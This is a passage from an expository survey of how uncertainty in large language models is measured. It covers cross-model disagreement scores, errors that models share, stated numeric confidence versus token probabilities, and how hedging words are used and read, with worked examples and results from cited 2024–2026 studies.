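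Training many versions of a large language model would be too expensive, so Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use existing models from different companies in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. MIT News described the work in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, where Hamidieh gives the example of asking ChatGPT a question repeatedly and then asking Claude or Gemini the same question.

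Their method needs only the text of the responses. The model under test gives n responses, r₁ to rₙ, and each of m comparison models also gives n. AU, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, is Lin and colleagues' uncertainty score from sample agreement, computed on the first model's own responses. With s as the similarity in meaning between two responses, the other two scores are

TU = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾),

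EU = TU − AU.

Here rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is response j from comparison model i. Total uncertainty (TU) is the average disagreement with the other models, and EU is its epistemic part. The next table applies the formulas to the bridge question with four comparison models, each of which gives the same answer every time.

| Model under test | The four other models | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1934 | Three say 1931, one says 1934 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
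| 1931 seven times, 1934 twice, 1887 once | All say 1931 | 0.46 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| Always 1934 | All say 1934 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1931 | All say 1934 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the model's own confidence in 1934 is 1 and EU is 0.75. Both can be high at once because they come from different distributions, and the combination is a useful warning.

The second row shows that EU, unlike mutual information, can be negative. It also shows why the name "total uncertainty" can mislead. Hamidieh and colleagues describe TU as the sum of self-consistency and disagreement between models, but AU cancels out of that sum, leaving only how much the model's answers differ from those of the comparison models.

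Hamidieh and colleagues tested the scores with Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The ten tasks included question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation, and they used Llama 3 70B to judge whether responses were correct. To keep the amount of computation equal, they computed TU from two responses by each of the five models and AU from ten responses by one model.

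TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German–English translation. With Mistral 7B, TU averaged 0.72 across tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods, which included semantic entropy and P(True). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, TU scored 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for AU. The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was smaller, from 0.53 to 0.58.

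Epistemic uncertainty (EU) was most useful when the model's own answers agreed, which is when aleatoric uncertainty (AU) was low. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones. Some earlier systems consult a second model only when the first model's answers vary, so they would miss these errors. EU separated right from wrong answers less well when AU was high.

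EU did poorly as a replacement for AU. Hamidieh and colleagues discarded the most uncertain responses first and measured the errors that remained over the whole range of rejection rates. EU alone left more errors than AU on seven of the ten tasks, and TU left the fewest on all ten. On HotpotQA, accuracy after discarding 20% of responses was 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU.

Disagreement between models is also a poor sign of error when a question has several right answers. EU worked best on tasks such as translation, where the models usually got the same questions right, and worked badly on summarization, where many different summaries of a text can be good.

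Tan and colleagues instead had a second model read the first model's answer, then used a classifier on the second model's activations to estimate whether the answer was wrong. Combining this classifier with one on the first model's activations gave the improvement in the last row of their table above. Even second models with 3 billion parameters helped a little, but larger ones helped more. When Qwen 2.5 72B checked the 7B version's answers, the best combination gave no weight to the 7B model's activations. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model's greater knowledge rather than its independence from the first model.

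### Errors that models share

Comparing models cannot reveal an error that they all make. In the third row of the bridge table, every model has learned the same misprint, so AU, EU and TU are all zero. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be too low when models have similar training data or biases.

Studies count shared errors differently, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen 2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. That is a percentage of all the questions on which Qwen made such an error, including those Llama answered correctly.

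Studies that look only at questions both models get wrong find much more agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong in one collection of benchmarks. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice tests raise these figures because each question has only a few wrong options.

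Open-ended numerical predictions avoid that limitation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives for human forecasters. The three models therefore provide much less independent evidence than three people would.

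The Colombian law results also show that disagreement can be informative when a majority vote is wrong. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. At least one model was therefore right on about nine-tenths of the questions that the majority got wrong. However, a single disagreeing model is weak evidence that the majority is wrong, since some models also disagree when it is right.

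A right answer can also look doubtful when other models share an error, as in the last row of the bridge table. The best single model in the Colombian test answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, 6.2 percentage points more than the majority. So on at least 6.2% of the questions, it was right and the majority was wrong. A score based on disagreement with the other models could have flagged those correct answers as doubtful.

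## What a model says about its own confidence

Most users see only what a model writes, such as "1931, and I am 90% sure" or "It probably opened in 1931". They never see its token probabilities or draw repeated samples. Written statements of confidence come from a different process than the scores in earlier sections do, though they look like reports of those scores.

### How a model produces a stated score

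When a model answers "1931" and then gives its confidence as "90%", it generates both token by token. It generates the score from text that already includes the question, the answer and the request for a score. No step retrieves the probability the model assigned to "1931" or counts how often it would repeat that answer. The model's activations may carry such information, and the model can be trained to use it. But a model may also write "90%" simply because high figures usually follow answers in its training data.

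The stated score has its own probability distribution. Suppose that after the answer 1931, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 9 out of 10, 0.3 to a score of 8 and 0.1 to a score of 10. Greedy decoding always gives 9, while the average over many samples is 8.8. If the decoder picks 1887 instead, the model scores that answer and may well write 9 again, even though the sequence probability is 0.1 for 1887 and 0.7 for 1931.

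Stated confidence requires only a few extra tokens and works with any model, but early studies reached different conclusions about whether it was calibrated. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) suspected that this was because the studies used different prompts. They tested 17 prompts on 11 models released in 2024 and ten datasets. Reliability depended strongly on the prompt, but some prompts produced well-calibrated scores.

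### Rising together, being close and being right

A model's stated confidence can agree with its token probabilities by rising and falling with them or by having similar values. In the next example, two models each answer four questions, and the two sets of answers have the same token probabilities.

| | Probability of the answer | Stated by model 1 | Stated by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
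| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Question 3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Question 4 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with the probability | | +1 | −0.45 |
| Average gap from the probability | | 0.275 | 0.10 |

Model 1's stated scores always rise and fall with the probabilities but are much higher. Model 2's scores are closer to the probabilities but tend to fall when the probabilities rise.

Calibration compares a score with accuracy, so a gap between stated scores and token probabilities does not show which of them is wrong. If answers like these are right 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, model 1's stated scores have a calibration error of 0.275. If the answers are right 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the time, the same stated scores are perfectly calibrated and the token probabilities are too low.

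### Thirty models on ten tasks

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made all three comparisons on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, released between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other 14 had also been instruction-tuned.

Eight of the ten tasks had a fixed set of options. They included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions. The other two, TriviaQA and CoQA, required free-text answers. For each task with options, Zhang and colleagues used up to 200 questions and measured internal confidence as the chosen option's share of the total probability the model gave to the options.

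The models had to give an answer and a score from 0 to 10, where 0 meant no belief in the answer and 10 meant that it must be true. The prompts for base models also included two worked examples, with scores of 5 and 6 in one prompt and 4 and 5 in the other. The prompts for instruction-tuned models gave the required format as an instruction, with an example score of 2.

Zhang and colleagues averaged stated and internal confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt. Across these averages, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48. Across the individual questions within a combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135. At that correlation, one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

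Much of the higher figure comes from pooling two groups of models, because instruction-tuned models had higher scores of both kinds than base models. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models alone. The averages could help someone compare models, but they are little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Instruction tuning affected the three comparisons differently.

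| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated with internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The rise in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054). The evidence for the increase in distance is only slightly stronger (p = 0.044), but the increase in calibration error is very unlikely to be due to chance. After instruction tuning, stated confidence followed the token probabilities about as well as before, but it was further from actual accuracy.

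Zhang and colleagues also report that the two scores are more closely related on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. Across all eight tasks, the estimated effect was positive, but the data were compatible with a large effect in either direction. The effect was statistically significant only when they left out Ruin Names, a task that asks which misspelling of an artist's or film's name is funny. Models did poorly on that task, yet their stated confidence followed their token probabilities unusually closely. Both scores may have reflected how familiar a name looked.

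### Why bunched scores carry little information

Suppose a model rates its confidence on an integer scale from 0 to 10, and gives 9 for 90% of its answers and 10 for the rest. The entropy of its scores is 0.47 bits, out of a possible 3.46. A reader cannot use the scores to rank the answers that received a 9, whatever the model's activations contain. If the model gives 9 every time, the scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

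In Zhang and colleagues' data, stated confidence scores were often near the top of the scale. Internal confidence also varied little in larger instruction-tuned models, because the probability of the chosen option was usually close to 1. The correlation between the two scores therefore depended on small differences, which may be why it rose with size among base models but stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned ones.

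Changes between model versions fit the same explanation. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points for the 14-billion-parameter base model, and the generation's average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation rose from 1.16 to 1.32 points for the 8-billion-parameter base model, and the generation's average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13. These are associations, and other things also changed between versions.

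Widely spread scores can still be inaccurate. If three answers have probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 and the model states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the stated scores rank the answers correctly but differ from the probabilities by an average of 0.44. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to their results, a wider spread of stated scores was associated with a higher correlation but also a larger distance from internal confidence.

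Changing the prompt altered the spread and level of the scores more easily than it improved the scores' relationship to anything else. Worked examples with two close but different scores gave the best results. Examples with two identical scores made the model's own scores bunch together, and a very high score in an example pushed them towards 8 to 10. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions and averaged the results for three models.

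| Text added to the prompt | Average stated score | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers or of the model's ability | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remarks, such as one about talking to a toaster | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match the score to the model's token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Even criticism raised stated confidence, and all three kinds of remark weakened the link between stated confidence and the token probabilities. The instruction to match those probabilities made no reliable difference.

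Asking a model for a confidence score can also slightly change the probability that researchers compare the score with. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request, accuracy stayed the same, but the average probability of the base models' chosen options rose from 0.57 to 0.62 with one of the prompts. They found no significant change for instruction-tuned models.

### Stated confidence and entropy

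Under the convention, stated confidence should fall as entropy rises. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with two prompts for each of the eight tasks with fixed options, for a total of 16 settings. They reversed the sign of entropy, so a positive correlation would support the convention.

Stated confidence correlated positively with the chosen option's probability in 15 of the 16 settings, and the correlation averaged 0.35 across all 16. Its correlation with negated entropy was lower in every setting and negative in 11, averaging −0.11. Taken at face value, this means that in most settings the model tended to state more confidence when its options were more evenly balanced, which is the opposite of what the convention implies.

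But the two comparisons used different measures of stated confidence. For the first, Zhang and colleagues took the model's score for the option it chose. For the second, they inserted every option into the prompt in turn, asked for a score each time, and averaged the scores. An average over all the options is a poor measure of confidence in an answer. If the scores were coherent probabilities, they would add up to 1, so their average would be 1/3 on every question with three options, whatever the entropy.

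The scores a model states need not add up to 1, so their average can rise with entropy even if the model behaves as the convention predicts. Suppose the model scores its choice 10 and the alternative 0 on an easy question with two options, but 7 and 6 on a hard one. Confidence in the chosen option falls from 10 to 7, but the average rises from 5 to 6.5.

On QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, stated confidence had correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 with the chosen answer's probability under the two prompts, but −0.36 and −0.14 with negated entropy. QQP has only two possible answers, so entropy must fall whenever the more likely answer's probability rises. Replacing probability with entropy is therefore very unlikely to have reversed the sign, and averaging stated confidence over the options probably did. This means the experiment does not refute the convention.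 A fairer test would compare both internal measures with the model's score for its chosen answer.

The experiments on free-text answers came closer to that. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, averaged the model's stated scores, and compared the result with negated semantic entropy. Averaging over samples weights each answer by how often the model gives it. For the bridge question, if the model's stated scores for the three years were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average over ten samples would be 0.54, compared with 0.33 over the three options.

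On TriviaQA, the correlation averaged 0.40 for ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models and 0.19 for the corresponding base models. On CoQA, the averages were 0.08 and −0.03. Stated confidence therefore tended to fall as semantic entropy rose on trivia questions, but hardly at all on conversational questions about a passage.

The prompts may have weakened the link because they paired example answers with random confidence scores. One sensible answer about the 1980s, for instance, had a score of 0. A model that imitated these examples would learn that the number has nothing to do with the answer. Base models depend more on examples than on instructions, which could be one reason their correlations were lower.

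### Faithful hedging

People more often express doubt in words than in numbers, and models do the same. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's hedges should match its internal confidence, a property they call faithful uncertainty. They measure internal confidence in a claim A by sampling:

confidence(A) = 1 − share of sampled responses that contradict A.

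They then estimate how decisive the wording is, as the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the response. In practice, a second language model makes this estimate. Faithfulness compares the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)| over the claims in a response.

Based on the ten samples from the bridge question, confidence in 1931 is 0.7. If readers take "It probably opened in 1931" to mean 70%, that response has a faithfulness of 1. "It opened in 1931", read as 100%, has a faithfulness of 0.7, and "It opened in 1887", also read as 100%, has a faithfulness of 0.1.

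A model that is usually confident could score well on this measure without ever hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues group responses by confidence level and give each level equal weight in the average. They report that current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and they treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

That baseline is correct for a model that never hedges. If its confidence levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its decisiveness of 1 differs from its confidence by 0.5 on average, so it scores 0.5. With the same spread, a model that hedged every claim to 50% would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, even though its hedges did not depend on its confidence either. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore do not by themselves show that hedges follow confidence even weakly.

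A faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model has learned the misprinted date and answers 1934 in nearly every sample, "It definitely opened in 1934" matches the model's confidence, but the date is false. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can remove. They argue that faithfulness is more attainable than separating all truths from errors, because the information needed for faithfulness is already inside the model.

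### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Readers could then learn what the word means when that model writes it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The study defines a hedge's meaning for a given model as the average sampling-based confidence of the sentences in which the model uses that hedge. Sentences with no hedge form a separate category.

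These meanings were fairly stable within a task. When the study used a hedge's average from one part of a dataset to predict the confidence of sentences in another part, the error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

An error can also be small because there is little variation to predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but the meanings of its hedges also varied least. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was only 8% of their mean, or about 0.07 if the mean were 0.9, so a reader would learn little from which hedge the model chose.

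For most models, hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Whether a model hedged was therefore a more dependable signal than which hedge it used. When the study excluded sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

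### How people read the same words

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how models use hedges with how people interpret them. They compiled numerical values for 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted values for GPT-4o's use of such phrases on science questions, choosing the numbers that best predicted which of its answers were right.

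| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The fitted values reflect how often GPT-4o's answers were right when it used the phrases. Duan and colleagues did not ask it what the phrases mean. By that measure, a reader who gave "very likely" its usual probability would have trusted these answers far too much.

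The exact figures may be unreliable. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that answers containing the word were never right, but it more plausibly results from a few bad examples or the fitting procedure. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received 0.355, which also suggests that the data could not separate the phrases well. The procedure also moves the values of similar phrases closer together, but it measures similarity by shared strings of three units. If these units are letters, it treats "likely" and "unlikely" as very similar even though they have opposite meanings.

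People also disagree with each other. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi to read 80 hedged answers in their language. Each person gave a lower and an upper limit, in percent, for how confident the AI model seemed that its answer was right. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language.

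Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the most doubtful expressions than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Some of these differences may come from the expressions themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote different ones for each language. The differences are still a problem for anyone who wants to use one table of meanings for every language.

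Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges converted to numbers, and finally stated percentages. The models often gave round percentages such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Some stated percentages were below 25%, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

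For free-text answers, hedges had a slightly lower calibration error than the average token probability (0.490 against 0.537), but both errors are very large. Token probabilities lose their advantage here because many of them depend more on how a sentence is worded than on whether its facts are right.

Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence, while Zhang and colleagues found that it made calibration worse. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models examples with scores between 4 and 6, which could have made those models less overconfident. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement they found partly to instruction-tuned models being better at following the required format. In both cases, the measured effect depends on how well a base model can handle the request.

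### Asking for words, numbers, confidence or uncertainty

The form of a request can change how confident the same model appears on the same problem. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object in one of three boxes. The clues settled whether the object was in a given box for 150 puzzles, but not for the other 300.

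The model should have expressed doubt when the clues left the question open. It failed to in 14% of these cases when it completed a sentence in words, where "might" counted as doubt and "is" as certainty. It failed in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), even though only a 5 counted as certain.

These requests may not have measured the same thing. In the numerical version, the model gave its score before any answer, so a 5 could have meant that it was certain, correctly, that the clues did not settle the question. The sentence version rules out that reading because "The pencil is in the blue box" commits the model to an answer.

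In another experiment, the same internal change affected a model's words more than its numerical scores. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 features, or patterns in the model's activations, that made it more likely to write "might" or "could". Strengthening them corrected about 94% of the errors in words and 30 of the 82 errors in which the model should have said "I don't know". It corrected only one of the 241 numerical errors. Before the change, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, which left little room for a shift. The results come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

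If stated confidence and stated uncertainty are opposites, a model that rates its confidence in an answer at 8 out of 10 should rate its uncertainty at 2. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) might offer a way to check this. In the study, 20 models each answered 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams under three different prompts. Accuracy was above 90% for responses with an uncertainty of 0 or 1 and fell steadily as uncertainty rose.

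Godoy's prompts asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, but the results refer to levels of uncertainty, and Godoy does not explain the conversion. If uncertainty was calculated as 10 minus the confidence score, the two are complementary by definition. The results show that the ratings predicted accuracy, but not whether a model would give complementary numbers if asked for both.

Researchers testing this would have to ask about confidence and uncertainty in separate conversations. In a single reply, the first number is already in the text when the model writes the second, so the model can subtract it from 10. Separate requests could show whether the two numbers add up to 10 and, if not, whether they at least rank the answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model rated one answer 8 for confidence and 4 for uncertainty, and another answer 6 and 5. The sums would be 12 and 11, but the answer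 with the higher confidence would still have the lower uncertainty.

### Where stated confidence helps

Stated confidence can predict errors even when it matches neither token probabilities nor entropy. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests, it outperformed the sample-based scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. Godoy also found a link between stated confidence and accuracy in earlier models, without access to their internal probabilities.

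Hedges can also help distinguish right answers from wrong ones once researchers have learned how a model uses them. When GPT-4o's hedges on grade-school mathematics problems were scored by how people read the phrases, their AUROC was only 0.41, so they tended to express more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. It rose to about 0.6 when Duan and colleagues used values fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. On a harder version of these problems, DeepSeek-V3.1's hedges reached 0.715 with fitted values, compared with 0.520 for sequence probability and 0.567 for perplexity. This comparison somewhat favours the hedges, because the other two scores did not require marked answers.

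A hedge also lets a model give an answer that a strict system would withhold. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model was wrong 25% of the time and had a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right ones. If it instead gave the doubtful answers with a suitable warning, users would still get the right ones. This helps only if users read the warning as intended, and the comparisons of hedges suggest they may not.

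Voting is a less demanding use of confidence scores because it needs only differences between them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question from GPT-4.1 nano on their eight tasks with fixed options. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three stated levels, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

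Identical scores could not have helped, because weighting every vote equally doesn't change the result. But the prompt for the plain vote did not ask for confidence, so asking for a score may have changed the answers as well as the weights. Counting the same responses with and without their scores would separate the two effects.
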